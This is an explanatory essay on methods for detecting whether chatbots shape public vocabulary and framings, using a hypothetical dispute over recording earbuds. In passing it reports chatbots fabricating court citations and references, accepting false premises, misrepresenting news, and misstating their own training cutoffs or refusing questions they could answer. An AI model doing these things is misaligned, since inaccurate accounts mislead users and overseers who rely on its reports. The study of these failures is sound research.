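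Human ratings are a more likely origin. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before and one from after training that included human feedback. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to complete. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The two versions also differed in other ways, such as training to follow instructions.

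Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, chosen to resemble the workers AI companies often hire to rate answers. Participants saw pairs of abstracts in which one version contained more of the overused words, and they preferred that version 52.4 percent of the time. A preference this slight could have a large effect if training repeatedly rewards it.

If so, chatbots' overuse of these words depends partly on a group of raters whom most podcasters will never meet. That makes a shared source less plausible, although the raters may have liked the words for the same reasons other people were starting to use them. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that chatbots are more likely to be speeding up existing changes than driving them alone. Speeding up a change is still influence if people would otherwise have used the words less.

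### News in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same pattern in news articles. For each language, he gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its completions with the real endings. He then tracked the 20 content words that the model overused most. These words became 15.1 percent more common on average between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while comparison words that the model and journalists had used equally often became 4.5 percent less common.

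Use of the model-favoured words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. It rose by 88.9 percent in Romanian and 25.5 percent in English but fell by 33.2 percent in Persian. Some of these differences may come from changes in which websites supplied the articles. Juzek couldn't control for this because the dataset doesn't identify the source of each sentence.

Pasted text is a serious problem here because journalists can publish chatbot output without adopting its vocabulary themselves. Even the tenth word on the English list was about 49 times as common in the model's completions as in the real endings. If chatbots use a set of words 30 times as often as journalists do, replacing just 1 percent of human text with chatbot text makes those words 29 percent more common, which is more than the entire English increase. The study is therefore good evidence that news language moved toward chatbots'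 vocabulary, but weak evidence that journalists' own vocabulary changed.

The other main weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini came out in 2025, after the period studied. If its training text included articles from 2023 and 2024, it could have learned to overuse words that were already spreading for other reasons. The study would then show a rise in the words the model overuses, even if no chatbot had contributed to it.

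Juzek replies that older models favour similar words. He repeated the ranking with versions available during the period, using 20,000 completions for each. The correlation with GPT-4.1-mini's ranking was 0.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4o, where 1 means identical rankings. These high correlations make it unlikely that the newer model acquired most of its preferences from text written in 2023 and 2024. But he ran this check only in English, and two rankings of more than 1,000 words can agree closely overall while differing in their top 20. Repeating the news comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo's own top 20 would be a more direct test.

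Yakura and colleagues' scores have a milder version of this problem. The models they used came out between June 2023 and April 2024, also after ChatGPT's launch.

Juzek's other checks concern the choice of words. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 reduced the average increase to 9.9 percent. Matching the comparison words by part of speech moved their average change from −4.5 to −2.5 percent. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, words for ideas such as "emphasise" and "importance" had risen slightly before ChatGPT and rose more sharply afterwards. These checks make a fluke less likely, but none separates pasted text from human writing. Juzek calls his findings correlational.

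### From words to framings

The word studies work partly because no news event prompts people to switch from one synonym to another. Public framings usually start with a news event, such as the rights group's report on the earbuds.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) separates changes in subject from changes in style. It sorted 829 words that had surged in biomedical abstracts into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Content words surged during the pandemic, while the surge in 2024 came from style words. A framing's vocabulary consists mostly of content words, such as "consent" or "bystander", so it is more likely than style words to follow the news.

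Yakura and colleagues could exclude most words that followed the news by focusing on words that ChatGPT favoured. Using the same method for framings could make the confounding worse. A chatbot that has retrieved the rights group's report may favour the consent framing because of that report, so the method would select the framings with the strongest shared sources. Juzek and Ward discarded words such as "omicron" because events explained their rise, but applying that rule to framings would leave very few to study.

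A synthetic control would also be hard to build. Yakura and colleagues had six years of earlier data for each word and thousands of words to compare, whereas a new product has no earlier debate to match. Framings of older disputes might provide a comparison, but the launch of the earbuds could affect those too, for example by renewing interest in doorbell cameras.

The experiment's results may not apply to framings either. People have little reason to resist calling a cup a mug, because the word doesn't commit them to a view about who is at fault. Someone who cares about access for deaf people may resist the consent framing, so researchers need experiments on framings and opinions as well as on words.

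Researchers can still compare synonyms within a single framing. Suppose news reports about the earbuds talk of "permission to record", while chatbots without web search prefer "bystander consent". If letter writers increasingly used the chatbots' phrase for the same idea, the news reports would not explain the change well. This would suggest that chatbots' wording had reached the letters, either because it influenced the writers or because they pasted in chatbot text. But the writers might have seen the dispute as one about consent even without chatbots.

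## Can framings found only in model outputs settle the matter?

A framing that a chatbot invented would be much easier to trace than the consent framing. If nobody had described the earbuds' recordings as litter before the chatbots did, the chatbots and the letter writers could not both have got the idea from a news report or press release. A model-only framing appears in model outputs and, as far as a search can show, in no earlier human text. It would work like the copying mistakes scholars use to work out which manuscripts are related.

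### What shared errors prove

Before printing, copyists reproduced books by hand and made mistakes, which later copyists often repeated. In the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Paolo Chiesa explains why textual critics look for shared errors instead of shared correct readings. Copyists working from different manuscripts can all transcribe a sentence correctly, so their agreement doesn't show that their copies are related. A shared mistake suggests that one copyist made it and the others inherited it. The consent framing resembles a correct reading, because anyone who followed the news about the earbuds could have arrived at it.

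Only some copying mistakes help show how manuscripts are related. The German classicist Paul Maas called these "indicative errors", after the index fossils that geologists use to identify periods of the earth's history, as the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *error (indicative)* records. According to his definition, quoted in the Lexicon, a mistake connects two copies if it is highly improbable that their copyists made it independently. Maas also held that a mistake in one manuscript shows that a later manuscript without it has a different source, provided nobody in the meantime could have corrected the mistake by guesswork.

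*Krytyka tekstu* (1994), a Polish translation of Maas's work on textual criticism, describes a manuscript of Sophocles' *Oedipus the King* from the tenth or eleventh century that lacks line 800. Some thirteenth-century manuscripts have the line, and no Byzantine scholar could have made it up, so those manuscripts must have taken it from another source. A framing is easier to correct than a missing line of verse. Someone who took the litter comparison from a chatbot might tone it down to "nuisance", and the researcher would then find no trace of the chatbot.

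Maas added that a shared mistake is weaker evidence when the copyists often made similar ones. If two Greek manuscripts are full of the same kind of spelling mistake, one shared instance proves nothing, but it would be good evidence if both were otherwise free of such mistakes. Likewise, the litter comparison is weaker evidence if it comes from a columnist who invents a new metaphor every week.

Even a good shared error shows only that two copies are related. The Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum's *Error, conjunctive* describes three manuscripts of a work by Thomas Aquinas. One has the correct word *omnia* ("all"), while the other two have *divina* ("divine"). If each of those two also has mistakes that the other lacks and that no copyist could have corrected, neither descends from the other, and both must have inherited *divina* from a lost manuscript.

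Textual critics therefore can't usually prove directly that one manuscript came from another. Maas held that they normally have to rule out that it was independent, as Castaldi (2025) notes in *Who Bears the Burden of Proof?*. Castaldi also describes one of the rare direct proofs. The copyist of a Munich manuscript of a life of Gregory the Great skipped some words and added them at the bottom of the page, but put the mark showing where they belonged in the wrong place. A manuscript in Berlin has the same words in its main text, at exactly that wrong place. A shared source would not explain this, because the misplaced mark was the Munich copyist's own.

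For the earbuds, similar evidence would be a framing that arose from a chatbot's mistake. Suppose the rights group complains in its report that people throw away old earbuds as litter, and a chatbot wrongly summarises the report as saying that the recordings are litter. People whose letters repeat the mistake probably didn't get it from the report, although a careless reader could have misread it the same way.

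### Striking similarity in copyright law

Courts face a similar problem when nobody saw the alleged copying. Ronald Selle wrote a song called "Let It End" in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. He later sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". Arrand Parsons, a music professor, testified that 24 of the 34 notes in the opening eight bars of Selle's song matched the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position, and that the two songs could not have had independent origins. The jury sided with Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the judge's decision in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984).

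Under that ruling, similarity can replace evidence that the defendant had access to a work only if the similarity practically excludes coincidence, independent creation and a prior common source. Parsons had excluded only independent creation. Both songs could have drawn on older popular music, including the Bee Gees' own. The Bee Gees had prepared a tape of similar-sounding passages from a Beatles song, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and other pieces, but Selle's lawyers never asked Parsons about it. Selle's lawyer argued that the Bee Gees should have to prove a common source, but the court required Selle to take steps to rule one out.

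A researcher who claims that a chatbot influenced the public has the same task, because the likelihood ratio compares influence with every other explanation of the match. The court also said that a repeated error or unexpected element makes a connection more likely, as it does in textual criticism.

The comparison is less helpful on access. Selle had almost no evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard his song, whereas most letter writers could easily have used a chatbot. The court thought it reasonable to require less similarity when there is more evidence of access, but that rule would be a mistake for chatbots, because the letter writers could have read the news just as easily.

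People may also copy without knowing it. A court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine", a number-one hit, in "My Sweet Lord". A letter writer could similarly pick up a framing from a chatbot and sincerely deny having done so.

### Planted entries in maps and directories

Some publishers create their own indicative errors by planting false entries. The telephone company in the US Supreme Court case *Feist v. Rural* (1991) had put invented listings in its directory. Four of them appeared in a rival's directory, which was excellent evidence of copying. The telephone company still lost, because the court held that copyright did not protect its listings.

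A planted entry can also become real. In the 1930s, a mapmaking company put an invented hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State. According to a well-known account, the company later found Agloe on a Rand McNally map and suspected copying. Rand McNally replied that an Agloe General Store stood there. The store's owner had taken the name from the original map. So although the name came from the invented entry, Rand McNally could have learned it from the store without copying the map.

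The same could happen with the litter framing. If a columnist took it from a chatbot, the chatbot would have influenced her readers indirectly, but their letters would not show that they had used one themselves.

### Four conditions for a model-only framing

These precedents suggest that a framing is strong evidence of a chatbot's influence if it meets four conditions:

1. No earlier human text that researchers can search contains it.
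2. People are unlikely to come up with it independently.
3. Chatbots produce it consistently, across different prompts and repeated samples.
4. People later use it in text that they did not paste from a chatbot.

The search for earlier human text is the weakest part of the test, because researchers can't search everything that people have written or said. A privacy campaigner may have written in a members' newsletter, a paywalled trade magazine or a column in Korean that the recordings are like litter. A model could have learned the comparison from some of these sources, and the letter writers could have heard it from people who read them.

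A search of a large archive can still miss many examples. If a framing appears in none of $n$ randomly chosen texts, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is about $3/n$. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 of 10 million texts about recording devices and finds none that compares the devices to litter. Up to about 3,000 of the 10 million could still make the comparison. The calculation assumes that the archive is a random sample. Newsletters, paywalled magazines and Korean columns may be missing from it, so searching more of the same archive wouldn't find them.

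To test how easily people come up with a framing, researchers could show the earbuds to 300 people who have not discussed them with a chatbot and ask what is wrong with the product. Even if nobody mentions litter, as many as 1 percent of people could still come up with that framing, which would be enough to produce 50 of 5,000 letters. The test also becomes harder to run once a framing has spread, because people who have never used a chatbot may have heard it from someone who has.

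Consistency matters because a framing that appears in only one answer in 10,000 will reach few people, and a researcher may have caused it by asking an odd question. A rare answer could still influence the public if a well-known columnist happened to receive it, so inconsistency doesn't rule out influence.

The more consistently chatbots produce a framing, the easier it may be for people to think of it independently. If chatbots from six companies all compare the recordings to litter without searching the web, their shared training text may make the comparison an obvious one, and people who have read similar text might also think of it. The companies' human raters may instead have rewarded the same kind of metaphor, as they seem to have rewarded certain words. A framing that only one company's chatbot produces is harder to explain as an obvious idea, but it reaches fewer people.

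Pasted text is hard to rule out because AI detectors are unreliable and people edit what they paste. Live speech is better evidence, especially if the speaker defends the framing against objections or applies it to something new. A caller to a radio programme who says that wearers should "bring their own bin bag" has probably done more than repeat an answer. But she could have read the joke in a newspaper letter that someone else had pasted from a chatbot.

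### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but means nothing. A researcher who first saw it in chatbot answers might think it was an ideal indicative error. Kevin Witzenberger of Queensland University of Technology told Freethink in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that OpenAI's GPT-3 produced it but older models did not. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it. The phrase has appeared in journal articles too, and it is hard to see why several scientists would invent it.

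But people had published the phrase before chatbots repeated it. Retraction Watch reported in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* that a Russian chemist had flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several other articles, most of which had authors from Iran.

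Magazinov speculated that "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appeared in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read across the page would have joined them. A translation error may explain the Iranian papers, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Witzenberger's team concluded that GPT-3 had probably learned it from Common Crawl, which would also explain why another company's model produced it.

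If both accounts of its origin are right, two unrelated accidents produced the same nonsense phrase, so researchers should be cautious about calling any framing too strange for people to reinvent. Attribution also depends on which sources the archive contains. Without the 1959 article and the early Iranian papers, the phrase would have looked like a chatbot's invention.

Chatbots may still have helped the phrase spread after 2022. Mind Matters' *A brand new type of glitch* counts 22 papers with the phrase, including one that the journal retracted and another that it corrected. The phrase could have entered the later papers from a chatbot, from an earlier paper or through the same translation error, and its presence alone doesn't show which.

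### Bixonimania

The origin of "bixonimania" is much clearer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the eye condition to see whether chatbots would accept false information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an article by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024. The fake lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one preprint included a statement that the entire paper was made up.

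By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the condition, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. Some scientists also cited the preprints.

Bixonimania meets the conditions on earlier text and reinvention better than almost any other framing, since its inventor knows where it came from. Anyone who writes about it as a real disease has almost certainly relied, directly or indirectly, on her team's material. But her team put that material, including the preprints, on the open web, where people could find it as easily as chatbots could. The preprints are therefore a common source. Citing them shows where a paper's information came from, but not that its authors used a chatbot.

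The citing authors evidently hadn't read the preprints carefully, because they missed an acknowledgment thanking colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. A chatbot may have supplied the reference, but they could also have copied it from a search result or another paper's reference list.

A detail that a chatbot had added would be better evidence. Suppose neither the preprints nor the blog posts had called bixonimania rare, and a later paper did. The paper would match Copilot's description, but an author could easily assume that an unfamiliar disease is rare. If a chatbot had instead invented an infection rate of 1 in 90,000 and a paper repeated it, a common source would be a much less likely explanation.

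The planting method would also be more informative if researchers planted a framing only in randomly selected chatbot answers and not on the open web. Anyone who then used the framing could not have found it in a preprint.

### Fabricated references

Chatbots sometimes invent publications, with authors, a title and page numbers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Nobody would independently invent the same case name, court and date, so a fabricated reference easily meets the condition on reinvention. However, the lawyers had pasted the decisions into their brief, so the citations didn't show that ChatGPT had changed their view of the case.

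*Read Before You Cite!* (2003), by Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, applied the logic of indicative errors to citations. It examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found that 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one incorrect page number appeared 78 times. It is very unlikely that 78 authors independently made the same typing error, so most must have copied the reference from someone else. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it.

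That study came out almost 20 years before ChatGPT, so a false reference can spread widely without a chatbot. People can also invent one. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", which nearly 400 papers had cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and many authors had apparently forgotten to delete it from a template. A researcher who found such a reference in papers from 2025 and did not know about the template might blame a chatbot.

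If no template or earlier paper contains a false reference, a chatbot is a likely origin. Two papers may share the reference without any direct connection, because chatbots tend to combine well-known researchers with plausible titles in their fields, and two authors who ask about the same subject might receive the same invented article. One author may instead have copied it from the other's reference list, in which case the author who copied it need not have used a chatbot.

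An author can also take a reference from a chatbot without taking a framing from it. Suppose a chatbot invents a study showing that people speak less freely near someone wearing the earbuds. An author who adds it to a list of 60 references may never have thought about its supposed finding. If the author instead argues that silence is the main harm of the earbuds and cites only that study, the chatbot more plausibly influenced their framing, though they may already have held that view and asked the chatbot for support.

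### Mixtures of ordinary framings

Since framings found only in model outputs are rare, a researcher might look for an unusual combination of common ones. Perhaps chatbots tend to describe the earbuds as a matter of consent, data security and access for deaf people, in that order. Letters that followed the same pattern might have got it from a chatbot, even though journalists had used all three framings.

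Such a mixture is often less distinctive than it looks. If 80 percent of news articles mention consent, 50 percent mention security and 40 percent mention access, and the three are independent, then 16 percent of articles mention all three. A news agency story that contained all three could also supply the mixture to both the chatbots and the letter writers. The researcher would need to show that the chatbots changed the mixture in their sources, and changed it differently from the way people do.

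In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied how such mixtures change when AI passes text along, as in the telephone game. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 chains for each starting text.

In a study where AIs passed text containing competing political frames along chains, strong arguments survived while weaker but valid ones disappeared when several viewpoints appeared together. If chatbots treat news coverage the same way, they would strengthen the best-argued framings and drop the rest. Letters containing only those framings might therefore reflect the chatbots' selection, but a good columnist also leaves out weak arguments. The chains included no people, so the study doesn't show whether people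 passing on the same text would have dropped different arguments.

Another of the studies is closer to the earbuds debate. Its starting text described three perspectives on organisations that collect personal data: the benefits of wider access, the risk of misuse and the effect on trust. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained. The share of texts acknowledging trade-offs fell from 100 to 59 percent. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" became 74 percent more common, while phrases such as "some argue" tended to disappear, so the model had turned a disagreement between people into a list of considerations.

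This change in structure might be a better marker than the choice of arguments, because a letter writer who is angry about the earbuds would not normally organise the dispute into pillars. But the chains didn't change consistently. An AI judge rated each text from 1 (purely a set of viewpoints) to 5 (purely a framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, with a final standard deviation of 1.88. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for this average, so somewhat more than half of the chains must have ended near 5, with a framework, and most of the others near 1, with hardly any trace of one.

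The count of surviving perspectives is also rough. A perspective counted as present if the text contained at least two of its keywords, so the count would have missed a text that expressed the idea in other words. A letter writer also typically reads an answer only one or two steps from the news, whereas these texts had gone through 100 steps. Even so, a news article about library renovations lost half of its quotations and hedges within one to three steps.

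Other changes would make chatbot text harder to recognise. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The gap between the most and least assertive versions shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60 on a ten-point scale, as all of them moved towards moderate confidence. A careful journalist also writes with moderate confidence, so a letter in that style could have come from either source.

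### A lower bound on influence

A chatbot's largest effects may involve common framings, which are harder to trace to it than odd, rare ones. Suppose chatbots lead 400 people to write about consent who would otherwise have written about access, and another five to describe the recordings as litter, a framing found only in model outputs. A researcher who looks only for such framings can find at most five of the 405 people affected, so the count is a lower bound on the chatbots' influence.

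The researcher can't estimate the rest by scaling up. If 80 percent of the chatbots' answers mention consent and 2 percent mention litter, multiplying the five letters by 40 gives 200 letters about consent, half the true number. The calculation assumes that people adopt both framings equally readily, but they might remember the litter comparison because it is odd, or reject it for the same reason.

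Even the lower bound is correct only if the researcher has correctly identified where the framing came from. If three of the five letter writers had heard the litter comparison on a podcast missing from the researcher's archive, chatbots influenced only two of them, and the minimum of five was too high. If no letter contains a model-only framing, the lower bound is zero, whether chatbots influenced nobody or changed how 400 people wrote about consent.

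## Do issues that arose after a model's training cutoff remove the shared source?

A researcher looking for earlier human uses of a framing can always have missed a column. One shortcut is to study an issue that arose after the model's training ended. If training ended a year before the earbuds went on sale, the training text can't have included the rights group's report or any news story about the launch. If the model's closed-book answers still present the dispute as one about consent, the model didn't get that framing from the report, even if every letter writer did.

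Choosing an issue that arose after the model's training cutoff excludes only coverage of the issue itself, and it fails to do that if the cutoff date is wrong or the chatbot searches the web. Even with the correct date and no web search, the letter writers may remember older arguments about recording, or predictions about earbuds like these, that were also in the model's training text.

### When training really ended

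Developers usually state a single training cutoff, but the effective date can differ between sources in the training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's "effective cutoff" for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles and measured how well several openly documented models predicted each version. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions from 2019. New collections of web pages contain many old pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly, so the older versions outnumbered the newer one.

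An early effective cutoff can mislead a researcher who wants to exclude a shared source. RedPajama's best match was from 2019, but its data contained text from 2023. Leaving out particular websites doesn't reliably exclude their text either. The developers of the Falcon models' web dataset left out Wikipedia's site, but Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia text in the dataset that other sites had copied. A few widely copied stories about the earbuds could get into a model's training data in the same way.

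In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model they tested 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events between 2021 and 2025, then looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Dates when answers got worse | Questions refused after the last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
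| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4's answers became less accurate for events after February 2023, but their accuracy didn't collapse until almost two years later. The cutoff a model states can be wrong, so it needs to be tested. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one about two years before its measured cutoff. Refusals are also hard to interpret because, as Pęzik and colleagues note, a model may decline questions about events after its stated cutoff even though its training text continued beyond that date. A model may therefore have learned from coverage of the earbuds even if it responds that it has no information about them.

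Pęzik and colleagues estimate the earliest date after which a user should distrust a model's knowledge, but a researcher studying influence needs the latest date on which any relevant text could have entered the training data. For open-weight models such as Gemma 3, which anyone can download, the release date sets a firm limit because the downloaded file doesn't change. A company can alter a hosted chatbot at any time, however, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that its behaviour may shift even if the model's name stays the same.

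The safest choice is therefore an open-weight model released before anyone had publicly discussed the earbuds. The researcher can also put questions to a saved copy of the model years later, which makes it a partial exception to the rule that nobody can recover answers a chatbot was never asked for.

### Turning back the clock

A researcher who starts late may have only a hosted chatbot whose training text already covers the launch. The researcher can tell it to answer as if it were launch day. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) measures how well models follow such instructions by counting answers that correctly describe later events. Counting works for facts such as who won an election, but a framing isn't correct or incorrect. If the chatbot mentions consent, nobody can tell whether the idea came from the coverage it was supposed to ignore.

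Another option is to let the chatbot search only for pages published before the launch. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this with nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For 71 percent of the questions, Google's date filter returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41 percent it returned a page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent. Later information gets through because publishers update old pages, attach links to newer stories and give unreliable dates.

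These leaks greatly improved the forecasts' Brier scores, from 0.24 when the documents contained no leaks to 0.10 when the leaks were serious. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50 percent" to yes-or-no questions earns 0.25.

Better filters reduce the problem. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing AI forecasters, an audit found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter. If these leaks were independent, a chatbot that consulted 50 such results would have about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one. The audit also didn't count predictions or speculation as leaks. That is reasonable in a test of forecasting, but an article predicting a dispute about consent could supply the whole framing without reporting any later facts.

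### Search brings the coverage back

Most people use chatbots that can search for newer information. The BBC stories in Suzgun and colleagues' test all appeared after the models' training cutoffs. On the questions about the United States and Canada, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4 made an average of 0.8 errors a day on 25 questions when it could search and 12.2 when it couldn't. A training cutoff therefore doesn't keep the rights group's report out of a chatbot's answers.

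These were multiple-choice questions, which are easier than open ones. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. Chatbots can also distort what they find. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites an October 2025 BBC and European Broadcasting Union report that found popular AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. A distortion could be evidence that a framing came from the chatbot, but accurate summaries and most inaccurate ones still depend on coverage that the public can read.

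The wording of a question may affect which coverage a chatbot retrieves. When Suzgun and colleagues inserted small factual errors into questions about real events, GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20 percent. They concluded that models often take the user's account of events as true and then look for information that fits it. They tested false facts rather than framings, but someone who asks whether the earbuds violate bystanders' consent might similarly receive a summary of the articles about consent.

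### New products and old arguments

Even with search off, a model and a letter writer can both draw on older debates when they respond to a new issue. People have argued for years about doorbell cameras, camera glasses and recorded phone calls, and many of those arguments centered on consent. Either can apply the idea of consent to the earbuds without having read anything about them. On the causal diagram, the shared source becomes these older debates, which reached the model through its training text and the letter writers through memory. A training cutoff can't block either path because the debates came before it.

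*Introduction to the ethics of new and emerging science and technology* describes recurring patterns of argument as a tool kit for supporters and critics of new technologies. Critics warn of a slippery slope, for example, and supporters reply that people will get used to the technology, as they did to contraception and IVF. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) proposes using these patterns to anticipate moral controversies, with an obesity pill as its example. If scholars can anticipate a new dispute from earlier ones, a model trained on text about the earlier disputes may produce many of the arguments made in the new one.

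Even a framing that looks specific to the earbuds may be old. Some deaf people objected to cochlear implants because they rejected the assumption that deafness needed fixing. A model might extend that objection to the earbuds, and a deaf reader who remembers the original debate might make the same point in a letter.

Psychology gives a further reason to expect such matches. *Frames in thought and Schema development* (Johansson, 2025) summarises research on schemas, the mental frameworks that people use to organise information. By default, people fit new information into their existing schemas because changing a schema takes more effort, though persistent information that doesn't fit can still change one. A model's training has a similar effect, because it makes phrases from past disputes about recording likely in answers about a new device.

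Knowledge from before the cutoff helps even with specific facts about later events. Without search, the models in Suzgun and colleagues' test still did far better than the 20 percent expected from random guessing, partly because the day's news often concerned new developments in familiar stories. A general framing is probably easier to predict than an exact name or figure.

### What a model made of the war in Ukraine

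A model and the public don't always reach the same position when they apply old patterns to a new issue. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model whose training text ended in September 2021. They asked it to write letters to the editor as Americans of various ages, races, genders and political leanings, and to give each writer's position as a number. They collected 8,000 responses on each of seven issues and compared them with a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans.

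On familiar issues, the model predicted political differences well. Across ideological groups, its correlation with the survey was 0.97 for approval of the Supreme Court and 0.98 for a total ban on abortion. It did not predict differences well on whether the United States should stay out of the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, five months after the training text ended. The prompt mentioned the invasion but gave no details.

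Survey respondents of nearly every political leaning supported American involvement. The model predicted much lower support, with very liberal people in particular opposing involvement. In one letter, it wrote that the United States should focus on problems at home and not act as the world's police. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model had extrapolated from left-wing opposition to earlier wars, such as the invasion of Iraq. The model had no information about reported atrocities in Ukraine or President Biden's support for the country.

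This result makes a closed-book match somewhat more informative than the shared stock of old arguments would suggest, because a match isn't inevitable. But if American newspapers had later filled with letters about the world's police, the model still probably wouldn't have been their source, since people had used that argument for decades. The comparison also concerned positions rather than framings, since the survey didn't ask respondents how they would describe the dispute. And the model was guessing what other people would think.

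No published study appears to have recorded a model's framings of an issue that arose after its training cutoff and then tracked whether they later appeared in public discourse.

### Arguments that come before the product

The war also shows that an issue can be older than the news event associated with it. GPT-3.5's training text could have covered Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the build-up of Russian troops in spring 2021. People had debated American support for Ukraine long before the invasion.

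Early discussion of technology is often deliberate. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, proposes studying ethical problems while a technology is still in research and development, by forecasting possible devices and their consequences. Three years before a company sold earbuds that record everyone nearby, a philosopher could have published a paper about them. Engineers might also have discussed a prototype at a conference, and novelists might have imagined the consequences. The model's training text could include all of this, and a columnist looking for background in launch week could find it too.

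The cutoff therefore has to come before the first substantial discussion of the idea, and the launch date doesn't show when that was. Searching for that discussion brings back the archive problem that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. The search is narrower, though, because the researcher only has to look for earlier writing about earbuds that record conversations, not every earlier comparison between recordings and litter.

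### Comparing the model with people who have no chatbot

Choosing an issue that arose after the training cutoff can't remove older arguments, so the researcher can instead measure how often people come up with the same framings on their own. Before coverage of the earbuds spreads, the researcher gives the same bare facts to a closed-book model and to a panel of people without AI access, and asks both what the main issues are. The researcher then publicly registers both lists of framings, the rules for recognising them and the letters pages to be searched.

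The description has to be neutral so that it doesn't supply a framing itself, for example "Earbuds that record and transcribe speech within three metres of the wearer." *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* used a card of verified facts for each of 30 real events and checked six models for prior knowledge of them. The models showed awareness in 7.3 to 24.7 percent of tests, and only 11 events were unknown to all six. A test using the earbuds would need a similar check, though a model that refuses to answer may still know about them. The study also included 30 invented events, which no news report could have covered. An invented product would show which framings a model produces from older arguments alone, but the public would never debate it.

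Open questions suit the panel better than a list of options, because a list would suggest framings to people. Johansson used open questions in Sweden to record how people described antimicrobial resistance, which was then little discussed. The researcher also needs to supervise the panel, since participants at home could paste the question into a chatbot.

Suppose the model's answers contain ten framings: consent, access for deaf people, data security, monitoring by employers, evidence in court, fear of speaking freely, the recording of children, help for people with poor memories, litter, and joint authorship (the idea that everyone in a conversation is an author of the transcript and should share control of it). The panel comes up with the first eight. People evidently think of those without a chatbot, so only litter and joint authorship can help attribute the letters to chatbots.

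Three months later, the researcher finds that 1,500 of 5,000 letters are about consent, 12 are about litter and none are about joint authorship. Chatbots may have prompted some of the 1,500, but this design can't show how many. Even the 12 letters are weak evidence if the panel had 300 members, because the 1 percent limit calculated earlier would allow for 50 letters. To bring that limit below 12 letters, the panel would need about 1,250 people, none of whom mentioned litter.

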